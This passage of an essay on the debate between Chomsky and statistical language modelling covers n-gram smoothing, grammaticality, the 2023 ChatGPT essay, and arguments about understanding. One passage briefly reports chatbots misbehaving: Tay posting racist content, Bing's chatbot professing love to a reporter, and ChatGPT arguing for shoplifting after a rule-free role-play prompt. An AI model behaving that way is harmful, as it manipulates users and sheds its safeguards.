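2. Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

He said it was fair to assume that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English. A statistical model would therefore have to rule out both for the same reason, although English speakers can tell that the first is grammatical and the second isn't.

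In 1969 Chomsky went further and called the "probability of a sentence" an "entirely useless" notion. Norvig takes his reason to be that a sentence nobody has said before would have a probability of zero, which can't be right because people say new sentences all the time. In the longer passage that Quine quotes, Chomsky gives a somewhat different reason. He was attacking the idea that knowing a language consists of dispositions to say certain things in certain circumstances, and he wrote that the probability that he would produce a given English sentence is empirically indistinguishable from the probability that he would produce a given Japanese one.

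Quine was puzzled that Chomsky had so quickly dropped the words about circumstances. Solubility would also be a useless notion if it meant the probability that a lump of sugar dissolves, regardless of whether it is in water. "Could you pass the salt?" is very improbable in general but quite probable at dinner when the salt is out of reach.

A language model's probabilities are conditional, as Quine wanted, because each depends on the preceding words. Conditioning also makes very small probabilities manageable. If each word of a 20-word sentence has a probability of 1 in 50 given the words before it, the whole sentence has a probability of about 1 in $10^{34}$. Nobody could measure that by counting how often the sentence occurs, but anyone with enough text can estimate the separate factors of 1 in 50.

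The remaining problem is that a model that simply copies the observed frequencies gives zero probability to anything unseen. The computer scientist Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, calls this overfitting and compares it to drawing a curve that passes through every data point exactly, which usually makes it bad at predicting the next point. The remedy is smoothing. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked out an early method, which Good published in 1953, four years before *Syntactic Structures*.

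The simplest method, which goes back to Laplace, is to pretend that every possible pair of words has occurred once more than it really has. If $c(v,w)$ is the number of times that $w$ follows $v$, $c(v)$ is the number of times that $v$ occurs, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, then

$$P(w\mid v)=\frac{c(v,w)+1}{c(v)+V}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 words and "green" occurs 1,000 times, followed 49 times by "leaves" and never by "ideas". Without smoothing, "leaves" has a probability of 0.049 after "green" and "ideas" has a probability of zero. With smoothing, "leaves" gets 50/2,000, or 0.025, and "ideas" gets 1/2,000, or 0.0005.

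This removes the zero, but it doesn't yet distinguish Chomsky's two strings. "Of" would also get 0.0005 if it had never followed "green", although "green of" is much odder than "green ideas". If no pair of words in either string had occurred before, this method would give the strings nearly the same probability, and Chomsky's claim about identical grounds would be almost right. Any difference would depend only on how common "colorless" and "furiously" are.

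Pereira's model gets around this by sorting words into classes. Each word $x$ makes some classes more likely to come next, and each class $c$ makes some words more likely:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(y\mid c)\,p(c\mid x)$$

He trained the model on newspaper text, using 16 classes that he did not define in advance. The training procedure adjusted the classes until they predicted the text well.

A toy version with two classes shows how this works. Suppose one class consists mostly of nouns and the other of everything else. "Ideas" has a probability of 0.01 within the noun class and 0.0001 within the other. After "green", the next word comes from the noun class 80 percent of the time, and after "sleep" only 5 percent of the time. Then

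$$p(\text{ideas}\mid\text{green})=0.8\times0.01+0.2\times0.0001\approx0.0080$$

$$p(\text{ideas}\mid\text{sleep})=0.05\times0.01+0.95\times0.0001\approx0.0006$$

The model makes "green ideas" about 13 times as probable as "sleep ideas", and it can do this even if neither pair appears in its training data. It can learn from phrases like "green leaves" that nouns follow "green", and from phrases like "new ideas" that "ideas" belongs with the nouns. Each of Chomsky's strings has four steps from one word to the next, and the advantages at each step multiply. An average advantage of 21 to 1 per step is enough to produce the ratio of about 200,000 to 1 that Pereira reported in favour of the grammatical string.

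To rule out the possibility that Chomsky's famous sentence had itself appeared in the newspapers, Norvig repeated the experiment on books from 1800 to 1954, before the sentence was in print, using Laplace smoothing and no classes. The grammatical string was still about 10,000 times more probable. The advantage presumably came from word pairs that occurred in the books, and Norvig found several. A 1942 book about Paris has "colorless green, like the glaucous water lying in a cellar", *The New Republic* printed "green ideas" in 1922, and a 1912 magazine has "Ideas sleep in books".

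Classes also help answer another of Chomsky's objections, that a child can't learn a billion parameters in a childhood of 100 million seconds, because that would mean learning ten every second. Norvig replies that nobody proposes learning them one at a time. In a model with classes, one occurrence of "green leaves" makes every noun a little more probable after "green".

So Chomsky was wrong that no statistical model could tell his two strings apart, and a very simple model was enough to show it. But this model has a memory of just one word, so it fails on "She never, ever, ever fiddles", as every word chain must. The test Chomsky made famous was much easier to pass than the one based on agreement. Even so, Futrell and Mahowald trace a common dismissal of current language models to his "colorless green ideas" example. They liken this dismissal to citing the Wright brothers' first flights as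 proof that jets can't cross the Atlantic.

### Whether probable means grammatical

A ratio of 200,000 to 1 doesn't show that the model distinguishes grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. Norvig points out that "Effective green products sell well" is far more probable than either of Chomsky's strings. It is no more grammatical than "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", but it makes more sense. Norvig counts sensitivity to this difference in favour of probabilistic models, but it also means that nobody can judge grammaticality from probability alone.

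Some researchers have hoped to base a theory of grammar on probabilities anyway. Lau, Clark and Lappin, for example, proposed that the probability of word strings could be the basis of an adequate theory. *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues, 2018) is a reply to their proposal.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, worked out how the two are related. They assume that a writer first has a message $m$ and then puts it into words, usually correctly but with an error a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, and that there are $K$ different errors to make. A correct sentence is then about as probable as its message. An incorrect one is much less probable than the message that the writer most likely meant:

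$$P(\text{correct sentence})\approx P(m)\qquad P(\text{incorrect sentence})\approx\frac{\varepsilon}{K}\,P(m')$$

In their example, suppose people write about one moon 1,000 times as often as about several, and any particular slip has a probability of 1 in 100. "The moon emerges" is then 100 times as probable as "The moon emerge", because the two differ only in the slip. But "The moon emerge" is ten times as probable as the grammatical "The moons emerge", because a message about several moons is rarer than the slip. GPT-2 also gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge".

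Hu and colleagues tested this account on about 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. The English models were GPT-2 and the much larger 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. When the two sentences in a pair differed by one small error, the models gave the grammatical one the higher probability about 80 percent of the time. Larger differences in probability also tended to go with larger differences in how acceptable people found the sentences. But when the researchers pooled the English sentences, probability separated the grammatical from the ungrammatical rather poorly. A randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Correcting for sentence length and rare words helped only a little.

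Chomsky had predicted this in 1957. If we rank strings of a given length by how closely they approximate English statistically, he wrote, "we will find both grammatical and ungrammatical sequences scattered throughout the list". He was right, and Hu and colleagues credit him with the prediction. If strings can be of any length, it is simple to prove that no probability cut-off can separate the grammatical ones from the ungrammatical. Suppose an ungrammatical string has a probability of one in a million. Since probabilities add up to one, at most a million strings can be as probable as that. A language has infinitely many grammatical sentences, so all but a million at most must be less probable than the ungrammatical string.

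The linguist Evelina Leivada and two colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the poor separation. They argued that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another, so a model that needs the comparison differs from people in an important way. Hu and colleagues answer that their own account predicts poor separation even for a model that has learned the grammar, because messages differ so much in probability. The overlap therefore isn't evidence that a model hasn't learned the grammar. They also find it puzzling that models almost always write grammatical sentences and yet separate them so badly from ungrammatical ones. Their own assumptions largely resolve this. If ungrammatical sentences make up 1 percent of what a model writes, the other 99 percent will be grammatical, even though some ungrammatical sentences are more probable than some rare grammatical ones.

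This reply defends the use of pairs, but it also limits how far they support Norvig's argument. An experimenter who puts "The moon emerge" next to "The moon emerges" already knows which is grammatical and has kept the message the same. The probabilities then show whether the model is sensitive to a distinction that a linguist drew. Chomsky's two strings don't make a good pair by this standard, since the second is several errors away from the first and has no clear message. The ratio of 200,000 to 1 refutes his claim about statistical models, but it is weak evidence of how much grammar Pereira's model had learned.

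### Grammar by degrees

Norvig's largest claim is that language is probabilistic, and his best evidence comes from listening. Suppose someone at dinner mumbles a word that fits "fault" a little better than "salt", with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If people ask for the salt 1,000 times as often as for the fault, "salt" is still the better guess by $0.4\times1000$ to $0.6\times1$, or about 670 to 1. Listeners have to make guesses like this because speech is noisy and ambiguous. Norvig thinks Chomsky might have changed his mind if he had started from listening, as Shannon did. Speakers already know what they want to say, so speaking is easier to imagine as a process without probabilities.

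This shows that people need probabilities to use a grammar, but the grammar itself could still be a set of strict rules. Norvig therefore also argues that grammaticality comes in degrees. Native speakers are unsure about some phrases, disagree about others, and change their minds from one day to the next. Dictionaries list "quake" as a verb that takes no object, yet Norvig found the sentence "It quaked her bowels". A strict grammar has to either rule this out as a mistake or allow it, and allowing it may also allow many sentences that nobody accepts. A probabilistic grammar can record that "quake" rarely takes an object.

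Uncertain judgments don't settle whether grammar is probabilistic, however, since they would be expected either way. Hu and colleagues treat grammaticality as strictly yes or no, but their account still predicts that acceptability will vary by degrees, because acceptability also depends on how plausible the message is and how many errors there are.

Norvig also accuses Chomsky of excluding the facts of usage from linguistics. *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* says that observed use of language may provide evidence but can't be the subject matter of linguistics, and Norvig can't imagine Laplace saying this about observations of the planets. But Laplace's subject was the planets, and the observations were his evidence, which is the same distinction that Chomsky draws. A better objection would have been to how linguists can use the distinction. If they can dismiss an inconvenient sentence as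 a performance error, they need a way to tell errors from counterexamples, and "It quaked her bowels" could be either.

Language change makes a better case for probabilities. Norvig borrows an example from the linguist Steve Abney, in which a fifteenth-century Englishman goes to the pub every day and orders ale while English vowels are shifting. If each speaker's grammar had a single switch for the vowel, one day the customer's switch would flip before the publican's, and the publican would serve him eel. But the change took about two centuries. A defender of strict rules could explain this by saying that speakers knew both pronunciations and used the new one more and more often, though this explanation still requires a number for how often each speaker used it, whether or not linguists count that number as part of the grammar.

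## The 2023 essay on ChatGPT and the claim that chatbots do not understand

Norvig had defended models that could rank one string of words above another, whereas ChatGPT could hold a conversation. By February 2023, three months after OpenAI released it, a hundred million people had signed up. On March 8, the *New York Times* published Chomsky's response, *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, written with the linguist Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, who was a director of AI at a technology company. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) called ChatGPT and its rivals "marvels of machine learning" but argued that such programs cannot think.

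In 2011 Chomsky had said only that statistical systems don't explain anything. The three authors now added that programs like ChatGPT lack understanding and that this limits their abilities. They thought intelligent machines might be possible, but not while such programs dominate the field. They also granted that the programs were useful in some "narrow domains", such as computer programming and rhymes for light verse.

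### From the falling apple to "ineradicable defects"

Much of the essay is polemic, but it contains an argument that goes roughly as follows:

1. Human minds look for explanations, and can find them from small amounts of information.
2. An explanation gives a cause, and implies what would have happened without it.
3. Machine learning programs describe and predict. They posit no causes or physical laws.
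4. They can learn anything, including languages that no human could learn, so they can't tell what is possible from what is impossible.
5. They therefore lack understanding, and their predictions will always be "superficial and dubious".
6. All of this follows from their design, so the defects are "ineradicable".

The essay uses an apple to illustrate the difference between predicting and explaining. Someone who lets go of an apple and says that it falls is describing the fall. Someone who says beforehand that it will fall is predicting it. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, that the cause is gravity (or the curvature of space-time), and that without gravity the apple would not have fallen.

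It is true that good predictions don't automatically supply this last part. Suppose a storm follows on 80 percent of the days when the needle of a barometer drops, but on only 10 percent of days overall. Pushing the needle down with a finger makes no difference to the weather, so

$$P(\text{storm}\mid\text{needle drops by itself})=0.8\qquad P(\text{storm}\mid\text{someone pushes the needle down})=0.1$$

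Someone who only watches barometers can learn how often a storm follows a drop in the reading. How likely a storm would be if someone pushed the needle down depends on what causes what. Records of untouched barometers can't settle that, because they fit the theory that low air pressure causes both the drop and the storm just as well as the theory that the needle causes the storm.

The text that trains a language model, unlike a record of untouched barometers, includes accounts of what happened when people interfered with things and explanations of why storms form. A model will predict the next word of an experimental report better if it has learned which interventions have which effects. Whether a given model has learned this is an empirical question, and the essay doesn't report asking ChatGPT about the apple. ChatGPT could have answered by repeating a textbook explanation, which would have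 proved little either way, so a useful test needs a situation that nobody has written about.

The essay also quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that scientists want theories that are powerful and highly improbable, and points out that language models work with probabilities. But Popper called a theory improbable when it rules out a great deal and so has many ways to be wrong, whereas a language model's probabilities are about which word comes next. In a physics textbook, the words "the curvature of space-time" are very probable after "Einstein explained gravity by", however bold the theory was. The argument would be stronger for theories that nobody has published yet, since no existing text makes their wording probable.

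### Explaining, grounding and using language

People mean at least three things when they say that someone understands. One is explaining, or knowing why something happens and what would have happened otherwise. Another is grounding, or connecting words to the things they are about, as a child does when picking the apple out of a bowl of fruit. The third is competent use, or following what people say and replying sensibly, for example by treating "Could you pass the apples?" as a request. The steps of the argument don't all use the same sense of the word.

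| Step | Kind of understanding it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Minds look for explanations | Explaining |
| 2. Explanations involve causes and what would have happened otherwise | Explaining |
| 3. Programs only describe and predict | Explaining |
| 4. Programs can learn anything | None directly, since this compares how programs and children learn |
| 5. Programs lack understanding, and their predictions are dubious | Explaining for the first half, competent use for the claim that they will misread sentences |
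| 6. The defects are permanent and limit what programs can do | Whichever kind the ability in question depends on |

The table does not mention grounding. The first three steps are about explaining. The first problem is in the fifth, where the authors draw a conclusion about competent use. They write that because the programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax", they may well misinterpret a sentence such as "John is too stubborn to talk to". Hardly any English speaker can explain those rules either. On Chomsky's own theory, children acquire their grammar unconsciously and linguists then spend decades trying to write it down, so he should expect someone to be able to use a rule correctly without being able to state it.

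The same problem affects the sixth step. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and their predictions about its effects were neither superficial nor dubious. Being unable to explain something limits what someone can do only when the task requires an explanation. Designing a better painkiller might require one, but the authors would have to make that case separately for each ability. Readers nevertheless took them to have set a general limit. In *Iconic leftist intellectual Noam Chomsky says chatbots are ‘marvels of machine learning’*, a report published the same day as the essay, Bove (2023) concluded that if Chomsky was right, the technology might remain "a toy and occasional tool".

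### Whether to terraform Mars

Chomsky and colleagues also argue on moral grounds that a truly intelligent mind restrains its creativity with ethical principles and can criticise those principles too. They think ChatGPT can't reason from principles, so its makers can only let it produce anything or stop it from contributing anything new on controversial subjects. Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, Tay, was closer to the first option. Online trolls fed it offensive material, and it published many racist and misogynistic posts.

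The authors describe the two failures in terms from linguistics. A grammar overgenerates when it allows strings that aren't sentences, and undergenerates when it leaves out strings that are. They say ChatGPT either overgenerates, by endorsing ethical and unethical decisions alike, or undergenerates, by committing to nothing.

To illustrate the lack of commitment, they print a conversation in which Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to terraform Mars, or alter the planet so that it could support human life. The reply listed considerations on both sides and ended by saying that it depends on one's perspective. When Watumull asked for ChatGPT's own perspective, the reply was that an AI doesn't have one, followed by more arguments for and against. He asked why an AI couldn't have one, and the reply was that it has no consciousness or personal experiences. Finally he asked whether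 its moral indifference was immoral. The reply was that a machine learning model can't be moral or immoral, and that the people who design, train and use it are responsible for aligning it with their principles.

The authors compare this last answer to the excuse of "just following orders". They also see in it something like "the banality of evil", Hannah Arendt's phrase for the thoughtlessness with which the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann helped organise mass murder.

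Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, replied the next day in a blog post, *The False Promise of Chomskyism* (2023). He disclosed that he was on leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He attributed ChatGPT's neutral answers to OpenAI's decision to use reinforcement learning to keep a consumer product away from controversy. He thought the people who condemned ChatGPT for not taking stands would condemn it much more loudly if it did.

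Other chatbot behaviour from that winter supports him. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which also ran on a GPT model, had produced declarations of love for a *New York Times* reporter and explanations of why his wife couldn't love him as much. ChatGPT would produce arguments that shoplifting is awesome if a user first told it to play a character without rules. The underlying models could produce opinions, but further training had suppressed those opinions.

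However, Chomsky and his co-authors also write that programmers had "crudely restricted" ChatGPT. They disagree with Aaronson about whether the restriction was a commercial choice or the only option with a program that can't reason about morality. The Mars conversation can't settle this, because a program trained to refuse moral questions might do so whether or not it could reason about them. A better test would be to give hard moral cases to a model trained to reach a judgment and defend it.

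### An octopus on the telegraph cable

The best-known argument about grounding is almost three years older than the essay and came from two computational linguists, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (NLU is short for "natural language understanding"), objected to the habit of describing language models as understanding text. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them:

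$$M\subseteq E\times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions, $I$ is the set of communicative intents, and $M$ contains each pair of an expression and an intent that it can convey. Understanding an expression means working out the right intent from it. They define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings. Its training data contain only expressions from $E$, so they conclude that it can't learn $M$, even in principle.

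They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus gets by with the kind of praise B used to send. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are and can't give a useful answer.

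The ending is the part of the story that applies least well to large language models. The octopus fails because nobody using the cable had discussed fighting bears, but the web has plenty of advice on the subject, and a model trained on the web can pass it on. The argument doesn't depend on the octopus failing, though, because Bender and Koller think that even in the successful exchanges A supplies all the meaning, by reading an intention into signals that had none.

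They are right that text alone leaves something out. A reader who had never had a body and had learned everything from text could work out that most people write with the right hand and that the heart is slightly to the left, but not which side is which. The text would be the same if all writers swapped the words "left" and "right" and lived in a mirror image of our world. But the reader would know a great deal about hands and hearts, and could give sound directions to anyone who does know left from right. The missing information may matter less in practice than the word "meaning" suggests.

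This argument and Chomsky's are independent. Bender and Koller object to what the training data lack, so their conclusion doesn't cover a system that also learns from photographs or from whether its messages achieve anything. Chomsky's objection would still apply to such a system. The computer in his 2012 thought experiment learned from videotapes of the real world outside a window, and he still refused to call the result physics. Bender and Koller's argument, in turn, doesn't require an inborn grammar. When the 2023 essay came out, Bender criticised it for dwelling on grammaticality, and called the debate about innate universal grammar "completely beside the point". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had attended Chomsky's lectures as a graduate student, quoted this remark in *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, a defence of the essay. He complained that Bender gave no argument for it and didn't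 acknowledge how much she and Chomsky agree about language models.

### Jesuits, broken clocks and a cat's legs

Aaronson had three other complaints. He pointed out that the authors never checked whether ChatGPT misreads the sentence about John. They had objected that machine learning systems can learn both that the earth is flat and that it is round, and Aaronson asked how a system fed false data could do otherwise. Children who read only flat-earth books would probably believe them too. And although ChatGPT doesn't learn as people do, he thought it had shed light on at least one component of the human language faculty, the part that predicts what comes next.

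Aaronson compared Chomsky and his followers to the Jesuit astronomers who declined to look through Galileo's telescope. Chomsky himself had for years cited Galileo as the model of a scientist who trusts a theory over untidy observations. Aaronson also called Chomsky the godfather of a failed sixty-year effort to build machines that converse. After complaints, he added that he knew Chomsky had never worked on AI, and had meant only that one faction in the field treats Chomsky as an authority.

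Marcus defended the essay's overall view, though he found the essay overwritten and needlessly inflammatory, thought it relied on anecdotes, and said it made little contact with the empirical literature. He also had a better argument than the essay's for the claim that chatbots don't understand, which was that one can't infer what is going on inside a system directly from its behaviour. For example, nobody thinks a broken clock has some understanding of time because it is right twice a day.

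He was answering Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher who had described ChatGPT's understanding as patches of competence separated by regions of incoherence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, then joined the discussion on the same mailing list. One of his former students had asked ChatGPT how many legs the rear left side of a cat has, and it answered four. Hinton put the same question to a young man who has a learning disability but gets by quite well in the world. The young man used his fingers to represent the legs on the cat's two sides and also said four. Hinton asked Marcus whether he was really happy to conclude that ChatGPT never understands from the fact that it sometimes misunderstands.

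Marcus replied that psychologists look at errors and at generalization to new cases. His example was Minerva, a language model that Google had trained on mathematical text, which could do arithmetic with two-digit numbers but failed completely at multiplying four-digit ones. He thought the simplest explanation was that it matched patterns against stored examples. This is plausible because there are only $90\times90=8{,}100$ ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a large body of text could contain most of them. There are $9{,}000\times9{,}000$, or 81 million, pairs of four-digit numbers, so a system that multiplies those correctly must be calculating.

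This is the right kind of test, and much better than the clock. A stopped clock always shows the same time, so anyone can expose it by looking again later, whereas ChatGPT's answers changed with the question, usually appropriately. But failing the multiplication test doesn't prove a lack of understanding, because most people who understand multiplication can't multiply four-digit numbers in their heads. Chomsky had made this point about arithmetic to separate what people know from the mistakes they make. Applying his distinction fairly means checking whether the system succeeds when it can write out its working, and later models do.

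Chomsky emailed Marcus moments after the defence appeared. He wrote that language models work as well, or as badly, for languages that humans can't acquire as for those they can, and therefore reveal nothing about language or cognition. He considered this flaw "irremediable" because it was a matter of principle. He argued that if the models got better at human languages, the flaw would only become clearer, because they would also get better at languages that humans can't acquire.

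A flaw that becomes clearer as performance improves can't be a limit on performance. The email is about whether language models explain the human mind, and a flaw in that respect can be "irremediable" however capable the models become. The essay's "ineradicable defects", by contrast, were supposed to limit what the programs can do. Chomsky kept to the email's narrower claim in *ChatGPT and human intelligence* (Chomsky and Mirfakhraie, 2023), an interview published on April 24. He called the models' need for astronomical amounts of data a "minor" problem and said a more fundamental one is that they do equally well with impossible languages. He likened them to a physical theory that lists things that happen and things that can't, without distinguishing between them.

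Another interview, *Noam Chomsky Speaks on What ChatGPT Is Really Good For* (Chomsky and Polychroniou, 2023), followed on May 3. Chomsky had a severe stroke that June, at 94, and appears to have published nothing about language models since.

### Aliens, sharks and frontier models

Other linguists have continued the argument, many of them in commentaries on Futrell and Mahowald's article. In their April 2026 reply, Futrell and Mahowald wrote that it is "hard to maintain" that frontier models, the most capable available, don't understand language at all. Understanding here means competent use of language. They allow that the models may understand differently from people, and they don't think the models have matched linguistic theory as an explanation of language.

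Part of Futrell and Mahowald's evidence is that anyone can now have a long, coherent conversation with such a model. This wouldn't satisfy Marcus, who wanted to know what happens inside the model. But they also cite experiments in which researchers altered a network's internal activity and observed how its output changed. These experiments indicate that models represent sentences hierarchically and use some of the same representations across languages. Futrell and Mahowald admit that the models' analyses of sentences can be wrong and don't always generalize as a person's would.

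They partly agree with Bender and Koller on grounding. They agree that there is "something off" about learning only from which words occur together, without any goals in communicating, but they think the field has largely moved past such models. Many current systems take in images as well as text, and an AI agent that has to get a user's program working has a reason to ask one question rather than another. Bender and Koller's proof was about systems trained only on strings, so it doesn't apply to these. It remains open whether a goal that comes from training is a communicative intent in Bender and Koller's sense.

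In one of the commentaries, Murphy and colleagues answered that language models capture statistical regularities but miss fundamental principles of linguistic structure. They cited their own earlier experiments, including one in which the model had to pretend that "glart" refers to a group of alien creatures and also to the action of pleasing, and then decide whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, who are professional linguists, weren't sure how to answer. When they tried it on current models, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer that Murphy and colleagues had intended. Its response included the caveat that the answer might change if the subject and object of "glart" were reversed relative to those of "please", as they are with "like". Futrell and Mahowald admit that they picked the most fanciful of the experiments. But most English speakers would fail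 this puzzle, so failing it can't show that a model doesn't understand English.

Philip Resnik, a computational linguist, had a better answer. He imagined aliens who come to Earth and learn to produce language by reading all the text ever written. Even if they talked just as we do, he saw no reason to expect the same mechanisms in their heads as in ours. Sharks and dolphins both hunt fish, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. A May 2025 letter to the *Times Literary Supplement*, reprinted in Language Log's *LLMs that quack like a duck*, makes the cruder point that something that quacks like a duck could be anything, including a doll.

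Like the broken clock, the doll is a poor comparison because it does one thing and fails as soon as anyone asks for another. Resnik's comparison is much fairer, but it supports Futrell and Mahowald on competent use. A shark that finds and catches a fish by its electric field is still hunting, even though it doesn't use echoes as a dolphin does. If understanding means competent use, the claim that chatbots understand nothing was no longer tenable by 2026. Futrell and Mahowald also think that dolphin scientists would learn a lot about catching prey if they could experiment on sharks, but Resnik doubts that they would learn how dolphins do it.

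## Whether a language model can be a theory of language

Chomsky complained in 2011 that statistical models don't explain anything, and a chatbot's fluency doesn't by itself show that he was wrong. Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist at Berkeley, thinks the models do explain language. He considers a trained language model a theory of language, better than anything Chomsky's tradition has produced, and thinks its success refutes that tradition. Many generative linguists reply that a system that could fit any data doesn't explain the data it fits. Futrell and Mahowald think language models give linguists new evidence about linguistic theory but don't replace it.

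### Two laws of gravity in one equation

Piantadosi argues that fitting a model to data can amount to choosing between theories. He imagines a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens in proportion to distance or to the square of distance. The physicist writes one equation for the force $F$ at distance $r$ that contains both possibilities:

$$F(r,\alpha)=\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{r}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\frac{1}{r^2}$$

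Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the first law, and setting it to 0 gives the second. Suppose the force is 1 unit at a distance of 1, and the physicist measures 0.26 at a distance of 2. The equation's prediction at that distance is $0.25+0.25\alpha$, so the best fit is $\alpha=0.04$. Allowing for a small measurement error, this favors the inverse-square law, so the physicist has decided between two theories just by adjusting a number.

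Piantadosi thinks training a language model does the same with billions of numbers. Different settings of those numbers correspond to different theories of how sentences work, and training searches for a setting that makes the training text probable. He points out that scientists fit models of hurricanes and pandemics this way without controversy, but "for sequences of words, everyone seems to lose their mind".

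However, hurricane modellers usually start from equations for moving air and heat, so they know what most of their parameters stand for. Piantadosi anticipates this objection by writing his gravity equation in disguise:

$$F(r,\alpha)=\frac{\alpha(r-1)+1}{\log\left((e^r)^r\right)}$$

The denominator equals $r^2$, so the second equation simplifies to the first. But someone who doesn't notice this can't easily tell which law goes with $\alpha=0$. He thinks a trained network is like the second equation on a vast scale, with a theory inside that takes more scientific work to find. He admits that nobody deeply understands how the models' representations work, and compares the field to medicine when doctors knew that lemons treat scurvy but not why.

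This comparison is a large concession, because lemons were a cure for scurvy and an important clue to its cause, but not a theory of it. The gravity example also works only because the physicist took a measurement at a distance where the two laws give different forces. At a distance of 1 they give the same force, so a million measurements there would leave $\alpha$ undetermined. Similarly, text can't settle the choice between two grammars that give the same result for every sentence people actually write, which is why Chomsky wanted linguists to test sentences that nobody says.

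### Anything goes

Chomsky's answer to such claims, in an email to Marcus that Piantadosi quotes, was that nobody can go to a physics conference and announce a theory that accounts for everything in two words, "Anything goes". Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, a direct reply to Piantadosi, make a related point with the epicycles of the ancient astronomer Ptolemy. He put the Earth at the centre and had each planet move on a small circle whose own centre moved around a larger one. If astronomers allow themselves any number of circles, the planet's position at time $t$ is

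$$z(t)=\sum_{k} R_k\,e^{i\omega_k t}$$

where each term is a circle of radius $R_k$ turning at speed $\omega_k$. With enough circles, this sum can follow practically any closed path, including a square. A close fit to the path of Mars is therefore no evidence that Mars moves on epicycles, because they could have fitted a square orbit just as well.

Large neural networks can likewise approximate almost any function in principle. But Piantadosi replies that networks with this ability differ greatly in what they learn in practice. A simple three-layer network has this ability but is bad at predicting text. Earlier recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, also did less well than transformers.

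Kodner and colleagues themselves cite an experiment that supports him on this. Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained several kinds of network on a small set of examples that fitted both a hierarchical rule and a linear one. Transformers apparently learned the hierarchical rule, as did recurrent networks with attention. Recurrent networks without attention learned the linear rule, as did convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition. Kodner and colleagues use this result against Piantadosi's description of the models as "relatively unconstrained", and they are right that it counts against him. But a learner that favours one of two rules that fit equally well is constrained in what it learns, so the result also weakens the comparison with epicycles.

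Piantadosi has therefore shown that a system can learn a great deal of grammar without the built-in principles that Chomsky's followers considered necessary, such as the rules that limit what a pronoun can refer to. This result is important, but it is not a refutation, because children might still have those principles and need them, especially since they hear far less language than the models read.

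Some generative linguists count the models as a success for their tradition. Chesi (2025) holds that they support several of its key intuitions. Futrell and Mahowald disagree, because the models descend from a rival tradition that studied words through the contexts they occur in. They think members of that tradition could reasonably say they had always expected this approach to work. But they say it would be "a striking victory for generativism" if networks turned out to have learned the machinery of generative grammar on their own.

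In *Modelling Language*, the philosopher Grindrod (2024) suggests giving up the claim that language models are theories. He thinks they are models in the ordinary scientific sense, like a scale model of a river. Engineers can experiment on the scale model, but they still have to work out the theory of how rivers flow. He also thinks a language model represents a public language, such as English as its speakers share it, rather than anything in a speaker's head. If so, differences between neural networks and brains matter much less.

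Chomsky dismisses public languages as artefacts, partly because borders between them, such as the one between Dutch and German, don't follow linguistic lines. Grindrod replies that economists can study wages in the north of England without defining exactly where the north begins. This is a good defence of studying public languages, but it doesn't answer Chomsky's own question about what speakers know.

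### From strings to "only strings"

Other critics think they can settle what a network has learned without examining it. Futrell and Mahowald trace this to an argument they call the String Statistics Strawman:

1. Language is a formal system that generates sentences from structures.
2. Language models, like Markov models, are statistical models trained on strings of words.
3. Since 1957, linguists have known that the statistics of strings are not enough to characterize language in the sense of step 1.
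4. Therefore, language models do not model language in that sense.

People who argue this way wrongly treat modern language models as Markov chains, because they change the meaning of "statistics of strings" between steps 2 and 3. The phrase first refers to what the model learns from, and then to what a Markov model stores, which is how often short sequences occur. Chomsky's proof was about models that store only those frequencies.

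A toy language of brackets shows why the difference matters. Every open bracket must be closed before the string ends, so a string may end after "()" but not after "(()". A chain that remembers only the last two symbols can't tell these apart, because both end in "()". A network that counts the open brackets can give zero probability to the string ending after "(()", so it predicts better. Training on strings therefore rewards the network for keeping a count, even though the count doesn't appear in the strings.

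In *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues contrast models that analyse "flattened" strings of words with a human mind that builds hierarchical structures recursively. They conclude that a language model "in its current probabilistic form" can never be the real thing. Futrell and Mahowald reply that this description of both systems could be true and the conclusion still false. Norvig had already pointed out that a grammar can have both trees and probabilities, and Futrell and Mahowald add that even grammars in the style of Chomsky's Minimalist Program can be probabilistic.

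Kodner and colleagues accept that a network might have learned human-like grammar, but object that the usual tests can't show that it has.

### Looking for trees inside a network

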